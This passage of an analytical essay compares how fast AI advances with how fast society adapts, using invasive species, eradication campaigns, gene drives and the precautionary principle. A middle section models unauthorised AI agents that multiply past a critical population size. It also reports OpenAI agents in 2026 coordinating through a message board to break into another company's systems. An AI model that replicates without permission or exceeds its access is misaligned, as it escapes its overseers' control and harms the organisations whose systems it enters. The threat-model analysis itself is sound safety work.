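People can also adapt without dying or going bankrupt. Individuals learn, firms reorganize, legislatures change laws, and social norms change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish changes that individuals can make alone from organizational and legal changes, which often require collective action. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while collective changes are much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still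 depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Norms vary even more in how fast they change. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), some stay fixed for decades, while others change quickly once enough people have switched, and a government can start such a change.

### The measured speeds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. According to an earlier analysis by METR (2026), they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

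The table compares this with the speeds of some social changes. The figures for individuals come from national surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, those for firms from the US Census Bureau, and those for norms from Gallup polls.

| What changes | Measure | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Time horizon, mostly on software tasks | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
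| Individuals | American adults under 65 who use generative AI | From 45 to 55 percent in the year to August 2025 |
| Firms | American firms that use AI to produce goods or services | From about 4 to 10 percent in the two years to September 2025 |
| Laws | The EU's AI Act, from first proposal to the power to fine makers of general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months |
| Norms | Americans who support same-sex marriage | From 27 to 70 percent in 25 years |

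The norm changed in one of the fastest large shifts that pollsters have recorded. Individuals have also adopted AI quickly by historical standards. Only about 20 percent of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first in 1981. But in August 2025, people were using AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Between the proposal and that date, time horizons would have grown about 500-fold even at the older rate of doubling.

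The growth of time horizons can be interpreted in several ways. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally easy for AI. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

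The largest doubts concern messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap shows that a tenfold yearly increase on METR's tasks can't be used to measure how fast AI changes ordinary work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the two kinds of data cover different tasks.

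### Which speed puts pressure on society?

The worry that institutions can't keep up is much older than AI. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler warned that societies would become unstable if the pace of change outran people's ability to cope. The economist Carlota Perez has found a recurring pattern in technological revolutions, in which institutions built for the old technology persist until a crisis forces people to rebuild them. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026) applies this pattern to the way firms value their employees.

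*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development. Adjustment costs would plausibly rise with the speed of change, and regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind. A political elite could gain a temporary advantage and use it to capture those institutions before they adapted. A short lag could then do lasting damage, much as a brief jerk leaves the ball outside the well.

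Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption is slow. In the model's terms, they think λ should stand for the use of AI in hospitals, courts and offices, which grows over years, and that we can learn little about r from a measure such as METR's.

Institutions can also respond faster than they did with the AI Act. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices. If an existing law is broad enough, regulators can often apply it to a new technology much sooner than legislators can write a new one.

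For harms that don't depend on widespread adoption, such as break-ins by a few criminals, r is close to the speed of the technology itself. Another objection, from *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that effects that start out gradual may not stay gradual.

In computer security, the speed of attack and the speed of adaptation can both be measured in days. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of their most serious flaws after a fix became available. By this measure, defenders were behind before AI agents could do much hacking. The internet kept working despite this 50-day lag because criminals attack only a small fraction of vulnerable machines. If AI made it easy to attack all of them, the same lag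 might no longer be tolerable.

### Technology that helps people adapt to it

AI can help people cope with AI, for example by finding security flaws, detecting fraud or teaching workers new skills, whereas the cane toads that spread across Australia did nothing to help native animals cope with their poison. The closest biological parallel may be that some bacteria mutate faster under stress, but even when an antibiotic causes that stress, it doesn't design the resistance. In Ashwin's model, a technology like AI could raise both r, the rate of change, and μ, the fastest change the system can track, so the danger would depend on which rises faster.

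Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about competition between people and machines. They think human ability depends much more on tools than on biology, so better AI often improves both sides. For instance, a team of human forecasters can use AI to make better forecasts.

AI can help people find and fix software flaws faster. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems from seven teams searched large programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. They found 54 and fixed 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per task. But Verizon's 55 days start only once a fix exists. Much of that delay occurs because organizations have to test the fix, schedule a shutdown and find someone responsible for the machine. Writing fixes faster doesn't shorten those steps, and it can lengthen the backlog of fixes waiting to be installed.

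AI may also help its own developers more than it helps anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the speed-up is probably due to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

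Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Much of adaptation is harder to check, such as deciding what a law should require or whether a safety test measures anything important. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). While that remains true, AI will tend to speed up the development of AI more than the supervision of it. The gap could close if models improve at judgement, or if people find ways to break supervision into tasks that a computer can check.

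### Signs that adaptation is falling behind

A growing lag between a harm and the response to it would suggest that people are not keeping up. In Ashwin's model even a system that is keeping up trails behind, so a steady lag isn't a sign of failure. For each kind of harm, researchers could record the time from the first well-documented case to a response that measurably reduces it. For security flaws, each year they could compare the time to exploit with the time to repair.

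A system approaching the point of no return can look much like one that has settled, because the gap seems steady. When r is 1.1 in the model, the system spends about 60 percent of the time before that point crossing the middle third of the distance. One way to tell the two cases apart is to measure how quickly the system recovers from small shocks. While the system is keeping up, its recovery rate is 2√(μ − r), which falls from 2 to about 0.6 as r rises from 0 to 0.9. But the usual statistical signs of slow recovery, rising variance and correlation, may come late. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that in a model with random disturbances, they appear some time after conditions have changed fastest.

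Researchers could also count how often rules and tests are out of date by the time anyone uses them. Evaluators already have some trouble with this. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities they track are becoming harder to measure. Another bad sign would be the same accident recurring at different organizations long after the first had published the cause.

Early losses are harder to interpret, because a population that evolution will rescue and one that is doomed both shrink at first. Biologists can tell the two apart sooner by checking whether resistant individuals are becoming more common. The equivalent for hospitals would be to check whether some have found ways to use AI with fewer errors, and whether others are copying those methods faster than new kinds of error appear.

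## Can a change be stopped or undone once it spreads?

A society that can't adapt to a harmful change in time may still be able to stop or reverse it. Australians have tried both with rabbits. In 1907 Western Australia finished a 1,833-kilometre fence, but rabbits had already got past it. In 1950 government scientists released a virus that killed almost every rabbit it infected, until rabbits evolved resistance and milder strains took over. The mainland still has roughly 200 million rabbits. On Macquarie Island, an Australian territory of about 128 square kilometres, poison, another virus and hunters with dogs had removed every rabbit by 2014.

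### Why most invasions fail

Biologists divide an invasion into four stages: people transport a species, they introduce it somewhere new, it establishes a self-sustaining population, and that population spreads. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 37,000 species have established themselves outside their native ranges with human help. About 3,500 of them do documented harm.

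Many species that arrive in a new place never become established. Under a rule of thumb called the tens rule, one arriving species in ten survives in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, so a thousand arrivals would produce one pest. But Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, cites a later study of vertebrates that found a success rate of about 50 percent at each step, which would produce 125. Roy and colleagues' figures match neither rate for the last step, since 14 percent of established vertebrates and 22 percent of established invertebrates do documented harm. Biologists have no single failure rate for all animals, so biology is unlikely to provide one for technologies.

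Newcomers fail when the climate doesn't suit them, when native species eat them or take their food, or when a small group has bad luck. Bringing in more individuals, or doing so more often, greatly improves their odds of surviving. Pearson distinguishes populations that can grow unaided from those that last only because people keep adding to them. People can get rid of the latter just by no longer adding to them.

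An introduced species can seem to be failing for decades before it spreads. The main reason may simply be that populations grow by doubling. If 10 animals double in number every year, they reach about 10,000 in ten years and 10 million in twenty, so if people first notice them at 10,000, half of that time has already passed. Other species spread only after they have evolved or their surroundings have changed, such as when an animal that carries their seeds arrives or a competitor disappears. Because of these delays, new pests would keep appearing even if all introductions stopped today, which biologists call an invasion debt.

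After the delay, a species usually spreads quickly and then slows as it fills the suitable habitat. The speed is hard to predict even for a familiar species. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that house sparrows advanced across Australia at 6 to over 100 kilometres a year.

### Eradication on islands and elsewhere

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiles records of 1,550 attempts to remove mammals, birds and other vertebrates from 998 islands. Of the 1,227 completed attempts it counts, 88 percent succeeded. The rate was 82 percent on islands where people live.

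These figures slightly overstate success because they leave out 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting those as failures would lower the overall success rate to 78 percent, and the rate for rats from 88 to 72 percent. Spatz and colleagues also say that people tend not to report failures. Most of the islands were small, and about half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of roughly ten hectares or less.

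Large mainland areas are harder to clear because the work grows with the area and animals can return from neighbouring land. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* found few large programmes to study, but in those, effort rose with area much as it does on islands. The sea is harder still. Roy and colleagues report that most attempts to eradicate or contain invaders in the sea and in connected waterways have failed.

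However, being on a mainland may not matter much in itself. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, examined 173 campaigns against weeds, plant diseases and invertebrate pests. About half succeeded, although the researchers counted unfinished campaigns as failures. After they allowed for other factors, success was less likely on islands than on mainlands. The size of the infested area and the speed of the response mattered more. When the area was below about 4,900 hectares, 67 percent of campaigns succeeded, compared with 33 percent when it was larger. In the larger areas, 47 percent of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of the first sighting, compared with 15 percent if they began later.

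Greenhouses had the best record, at 92 percent. A greenhouse has walls, and its owner can reach every plant and has a strong financial reason to act. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a company's own test network, where staff can switch off every machine. Outdoors, even a small infestation can be too large to eradicate. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* cites earlier research that found managers of American national parks were unlikely to eradicate an invasive plant once it covered more than one hectare.

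Removing an invader doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Brown tree snakes wiped out the Guam flycatcher, a bird that lived nowhere else, and killing every snake on Guam would not bring it back. Some ecosystems also stay in their new state after the invader has gone, an effect called hysteresis.

### Populations that die out below a certain size

Eradication is easier when small populations can't sustain themselves. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing silver survived longer in groups than alone. Many animals also find mates or fend off predators more easily in larger groups. When a population grows better because it is larger, biologists call this an Allee effect. In the strong form, a population below a critical size shrinks. A common equation for growth per animal is

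g = r(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of animals, A is the critical size, K is the most the habitat can support, and r sets the speed. Growth is negative whenever N is less than A.

Suppose a colony has 1,000 moths and needs at least 100 to sustain itself. Killing 95 percent of them leaves 50, too few to recover. Suckling and Tobin point out that pest controllers can therefore eradicate such a population without paying to kill every last moth. American foresters use this approach against the spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. They find new colonies ahead of the main front and often spread an artificial version of the female's scent, so that males can't find mates. The programme has cut the moth's rate of spread by more than half.

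Few pests may have an Allee effect that makes them easier to eradicate. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* (Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have measured few Allee effects in nature, and uses a computer simulation to test whether people could create one in stoats.

Genetic engineers can design a genetic change that needs a critical number of carriers to spread. A parent normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its young. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed on more often than that, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms its carriers. Engineers might use one to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* distinguishes global drives, which can spread from almost any starting number,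 from confined drives, which die out unless more than a certain share of the population carries them.

One way to confine a drive is to make hybrids between engineered and wild insects unhealthy. While engineered insects are rare, they mostly mate with wild ones and have weak young, so the drive disappears. Once they are common, the wild insects suffer more. If a hybrid has half the fitness of a wild insect and a fully engineered one has 90 percent, the drive spreads only when its share of the genes exceeds

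0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 56 percent.

*Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives* compares three designs, each carrying a gene that reduces fitness by 10 percent. A drive spreads only if engineered insects make up at least 3, 34 or 72 percent of the population, depending on the design. Reaching 72 percent means releasing about 2.6 engineered insects for every wild one, which is a lot of work but makes an accidental takeover very unlikely.

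A confined drive has worked in the laboratory. Champer, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive system for regional population modification*, released one into a large cage of fruit flies at 24 percent of the population, and it spread through the cage in six generations. Its threshold, the share of the population it must exceed to spread, must therefore have been below 24 percent in the cage. Such a drive may be harder to confine in open country. According to *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, a drive with a threshold below 50 percent can usually still advance as a wave, because insects at the front keep raising its share of the neighboring population above the threshold.

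In *Spatial gene drives and pushed genetic waves* (2017), Hidenori Tanaka and two colleagues calculated that some gene drives, which reduce their carriers' fitness by roughly 50 to 70 percent, spread only if the first release is large and dense enough. If engineers also made the carriers vulnerable to a chemical harmless to wild insects, people could stop the wave with strips of land treated with it, even if the strips had gaps.

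### A critical size for a population of AI agents

Tanaka has since applied the idea of a critical size to AI. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, published in October 2026, he and Erin Crawley model a population of agents operating without permission. The agents work together on one attempt after another to add more agents. Each attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with their number, N. A success adds κ agents for each existing one, and in the time an attempt takes, a fraction μ of the agents is shut down or lost. On average the population grows when

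κp(N) > μ.

If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the chance of success must exceed 0.2. Suppose that ten agents succeed 10 percent of the time and that

p(N) = 1 − 0.9(N/10)^(−0.1).

The chance of success then reaches 0.2 when N/10 = (0.9/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 3.2, which makes the critical population about 32.

| Number of agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | Shrinks by 5 percent |
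| 32 | 20 percent | None |
| 100 | 29 percent | Grows by 4 percent |
| 1,000 | 43 percent | Grows by 12 percent |

If the agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success however many there were, so the population would have no critical size. A test of a few agents would then be a fair guide to a large group, but it might not be if the agents work together. A laboratory that tested ten of the agents in the table would see the population die out and might wrongly conclude that 100 would too.

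Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the agents' collective abilities change. They want developers to estimate the threshold again for every new model, because it would be lower for more capable agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for teams of up to 16.

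The model assumes that computers and other resources never run short, that the share of agents lost is the same at every population size, and that a success adds agents in proportion to the current number. A large population would probably be easier to notice, which would raise μ. Teamwork can also get harder as a group grows. In one variant of the model, agents get in one another's way, and only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. In another, coordination becomes a bottleneck, and every population shrinks if the benefits of teamwork are too small.

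The threshold is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a cybersecurity test, which didn't measure the ability to add agents. The exponent, 0.1 in the example above, came out between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on each agent's reasoning effort. Those values would put the critical population in the example anywhere from 55 to 1,100, so a developer could not safely run 500 agents based on such an estimate.

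The same sensitivity can help defenders. Doubling the loss rate in the example to 0.2 would raise the critical population from 32 to about 580, and raising it to 0.5 would prevent a population of any size from growing.

Staying just under the threshold is not safe, because even an accurate threshold would hold only on average. A group of 25 agents is below the critical size, but each attempt has an 18 percent chance of success, and one success would increase the group to about 35.

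Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near its threshold. Their 10,000-agent comparison is also less alarming than it sounds, because those agents worked for OpenAI with its permission. A large authorized group becomes dangerous in this way only if many of its members misbehave together. That is no longer purely hypothetical, since the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 had coordinated through a shared message board.

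### Forty years of viruses and worms

Boudry cites computer viruses and worms, which he calls a "decades-long natural experiment", as evidence that defenders could keep feral AI in check. They have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not brought down the internet or civilization.

Societies have absorbed the harm from some computer worms that spread widely. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to respond. It slowed parts of the internet and disabled some cash machines, but engineers blocked its traffic and repaired the flaw it had exploited. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later, but it did little damage after the first year or so.

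Luck has helped too. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. It slowed sharply when a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing this would switch the worm off.

The usual reply is that worms don't plan or learn, and have only a fixed set of ways to attack. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, a worm's copies mostly work separately, so once enough owners have repaired the flaw it exploits, the worm declines however many copies exist. An agent that could look for another flaw might maintain its chance of success despite defenders' efforts to reduce it.

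This reply is right that worms don't plan or learn, but the criminals who write them do, and they have been improving their programs for decades without overwhelming the defenders. AI agents wouldn't have to wait for a human to work out the next version, and they could develop new versions on many machines at once, though defenders can use AI as well.

AI agents are also harder to spread than worms because they need far more storage and computing power. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and could run on any machine with the right flaw, whereas the most capable downloadable models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need specialized chips. One of Boudry's readers argued that an AI trying to improve itself would have to steal so much computing power that it could not hide. This obstacle shrinks as developers fit more ability into smaller models.

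The history of malware is therefore good evidence that self-copying alone doesn't lead to catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that can change their methods.

### Technologies that people withdrew

Most technologies can't copy themselves, so people can in principle stop using them. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly, although doctors already knew lead was poisonous. American filling stations started selling unleaded petrol widely in the mid-1970s, largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to meet new pollution rules. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The amount of lead in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s, but lead from exhaust is still in the soil beside old roads.

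The insecticide DDT has been partly withdrawn. It thinned the eggshells of birds of prey, and the United States banned most uses in 1972. A treaty adopted in 2001 now limits it to controlling insects that carry disease, mainly malaria mosquitoes. Known nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska rose from 417 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007, although protection from hunters also helped. Farmers had other insecticides to turn to, and many insects had become resistant to DDT anyway.

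AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, have been much harder to withdraw. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those already on private computers. By contrast, when OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to ChatGPT flattered users too much, it was able to withdraw the update within days because the model ran only on computers that OpenAI controlled.

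| Technology | What use depended on | Replacement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | New fuel from refineries | Unleaded petrol | Lead in soil |
| DDT | New supplies from factories | Other insecticides | Residues, and use against malaria |
| LLaMA's weights | A copy and a suitable computer | Newer models | Private copies that still work |
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI's own computers | The previous version | Very little |

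Leaded petrol and DDT resemble the populations that last only because people keep adding to them. Drivers burned their petrol and had to buy more, so governments could end its use by dealing with a limited number of refineries. People also rarely had to give up something valuable. Drivers kept their cars, farmers could still kill insects, and officials made an exception for malaria, where DDT was hardest to replace. Ending the use of gases that damage the ozone layer also required few sacrifices. Even so, leaded petrol remained in use for nearly a century.

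People can keep running a downloaded model without its maker's help, so its use falls mainly when a better model replaces it. Few people still run the original LLaMA, because newer models are much more capable. Replacement removes most ordinary faults from use in this way. It doesn't help if an old model has a specific dangerous ability, such as giving useful advice on making a biological weapon, because the few people who want that ability have a strong reason to keep their copies. The largest models still need expensive chips, which many users rent. The firms that rent them out could refuse to run a particular model, but they would first have to find out what their customers are running.

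## The precautionary principle applied to new technology

Nobody can recall a private copy of an AI model, so regulators who fear a release have to act before it happens, when they usually have the least evidence of harm. The precautionary principle, the best-known rule for such decisions, began in environmental policy. West German officials worked with an early form of it in the 1970s, and governments at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit adopted the version that people usually quote. Under the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

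This is a weak form of the principle, because it only removes an excuse for inaction. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls such versions a truism, though a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before accepting any regulation. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, endorsed the strong form, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

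As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, developers would have to show that a product is safe to some agreed standard, not that it is completely safe, and much of the dispute is about how high to set that standard. The burden of proof also affects what people find out. Requiring a company to show safety gives it a reason to run tests, but if it may sell a product until someone proves harm, it has a reason not to look for harm.

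Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, distinguishes four versions, which the table applies to a genetically modified crop.

| Version | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty must not prevent regulation | Officials may restrict the crop before anyone has proved harm |
| Margin of safety | People stay well below the level where harm is expected | Farmers leave wider gaps between fields than pollen usually crosses |
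| Best available technology | Developers use the best safeguards unless they show there is no appreciable risk | The company makes the plants sterile if it can |
| Prohibitory | Nobody proceeds until the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Nobody plants the crop until the company has shown this |

In 2000, governments applied the principle to genetic engineering by adopting the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms without scientific certainty that they do harm. Regulators mostly took milder measures with nanotechnology. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised in 2004 against using free nanoparticles to clean polluted land until scientists knew more about them, and a 2009 EU law required cosmetics companies to give six months' notice before selling most products that contain nanomaterials. An open letter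 of March 2023 applied something close to the strong form to AI. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend the strong form of the principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, but only against ruin, by which they mean worldwide harm from which there is no recovery. For smaller dangers, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They use the example of a gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing. A bet that seems reasonable to make once may ruin him if he makes it repeatedly.

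If each exposure has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin over n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An event with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring on each exposure has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 exposures (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk, which reaches the same probability after about 10,000 exposures.

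They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument goes too far, because banning a crop might also have one chance in a billion of contributing to ruin, for example if the crop would have survived a plant disease that destroys the others. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the calculation could not show which is better. The argument about repeated bets holds even if the harm is finite, as long as ruin is very bad and people keep taking the risk.

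Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great damage, but mostly in one region, and scientists have studied radiation for a long time. Modified crops can breed with wild relatives, farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas, and almost everyone eats the products. Taleb and colleagues worry less about conventional breeding because they expect a harmful variety to die out locally before it becomes common.

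### Are the bets separate, and is the damage permanent?

The 63 percent figure depends on each release having the same, independent chance of causing ruin. The table shows three cases in which the first release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing ruin.

| How the releases are related | Chance of ruin over 1,000 releases |
|---|---|
| Each has its own 0.1 percent chance | 63 percent |
| The chance falls by 1 percent of its value with each release | 10 percent |
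| There is a 1 percent chance that every release carries a 10 percent risk, and otherwise none carries any | 1 percent |

When the danger lies in the technology as a whole, a thousand releases are little more than one test of whether it is safe. Farmers who plant the same modified gene in a million fields are mostly repeating one test. A new gene is closer to a new test, and so is a new AI model, although all copies of one model share most of its flaws.

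Taleb and colleagues argue that a good safety record doesn't show a technology is safe, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show the game is safe. They are right when the probability of disaster is small. Even 1,000 independent releases without a disaster can't rule out a risk of about 0.3 percent per release at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

It's less clear that damage from modified crops would be permanent. In an experiment published in 2001, Michael Crawley and colleagues planted modified and ordinary rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 British habitats and followed them for ten years. The modified plants were no more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones, and all the rape, maize and beet died out within four years. Most crops, unlike Austin's rabbits, do badly without people. The added genes, such as those for resistance to weedkiller, would not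 have helped a wild plant much, but a gene for surviving drought might help one and so spread further.

Even a crop that spread widely would be far from ruining humanity. Taleb and colleagues think nobody has to describe the route to ruin in advance; for the precautionary principle to apply, it is enough that harm could spread through a connected system. But that standard seems to cover too much. For almost a century, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to alter genes at random, and farmers have grown thousands of the resulting varieties, which don't fit neatly into either gradual breeding or engineering. Taleb and colleagues also trust natural variation because life has survived trillions of small changes. But only survivors can look back on such a record, so it is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

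### Late lessons and false alarms

Supporters of precaution also argue from history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 cases, including asbestos, in which governments did too little after an early warning. The agency drew 12 lessons from them, including the need to monitor for harm over the long term and to compare a product with its alternatives. A second volume, published in 2013, adds cases such as leaded petrol and DDT, and treats genetically modified crops and nanotechnology as emerging issues.

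For the first volume, the agency asked authors to find the dates of the early warnings and trace what people did about them. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it also asked them to judge decisions by the spirit of the times. That guards against some hindsight, but the agency had still chosen cases in which the warning was right. Almost any product that turns out to be harmful had an early critic, and so did many harmless ones. A collection of disasters can show that governments sometimes ignore good warnings, but not what share of warnings are good. For the second volume, the editor and a group of advisers chose the topics. The authors had often worked on these topics for years, which gave them expertise but perhaps also committed them to a side.

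The agency had invited industry to suggest examples of false alarms for the first volume but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They agreed with the critics on only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

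The 88 cases were a list of complaints, mostly from a few books and articles, rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution. The definition of a false alarm also keeps the count low, because it excludes unsettled cases by requiring evidence that gives at least "high confidence" that there was no harm. If half of these proved harmless, the total could rise from four to about 18. Mobile phones were one of the unsettled cases, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably don't cause brain cancer. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original study also labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

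Hansen and Tickner exclude alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That false alarm still did harm, because it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, and measles returned.

A low rate of false alarms may mean that officials are waiting too long to act. If they took precautions against every 10 percent chance of a disaster, about nine in ten of those precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, but many would still have been worth taking.

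### What precaution costs

Sunstein objects that the strong form rules out every option, including doing nothing. A government that must avoid any possible harm can't allow a modified rice that might damage wild plants, but it can't ban the rice either if children will go blind without the vitamin it supplies. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice new losses more than benefits they never had, and because they wrongly believe that nature is benign. The philosopher Daniel Steel would apply the same test to a precaution as to the danger it is meant to prevent. This avoids the contradiction, but people then have to compare the risks on both sides, which is what critics of the strong form wanted.

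Golden Rice is genetically modified to make a precursor of vitamin A. Boudry wrote in 2026 that a ban on it led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. That number is plausible, because the World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children a year go blind from vitamin A deficiency. Preventing 1 percent of cases at the lower estimate for ten years would have spared 25,000 children.

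Boudry's explanation is too simple, though, because there was no single ban. The first version of the rice, announced in 2000, contained too little of the nutrient, and a later one yielded poorly in field trials. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024, citing scientific uncertainty about its safety. Precaution caused some of the delay, but nobody has shown that it caused all of it. Taleb and colleagues also argue that governments can supply vitamin A by other means, such as fortified food. That weakens the case for the rice only where those programmes reach the children who need them.

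Boudry also says that excessive caution about nuclear power caused billions of tonnes of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. These figures are reasonable, though the number of deaths may be too low. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If precaution prevented the world from generating even 5 percent more nuclear power, it led to about 90,000 deaths and 3 billion tonnes of emissions. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, although safety rules account for part of those costs. The example counts against the strong form of the principle, but not against the version proposed by Taleb and colleagues, who would have allowed the reactors.

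In a third example, Boudry says that Denmark and Britain suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots. Britain never suspended it, but did offer younger adults a different vaccine because the balance of risks was less favourable for them.

### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

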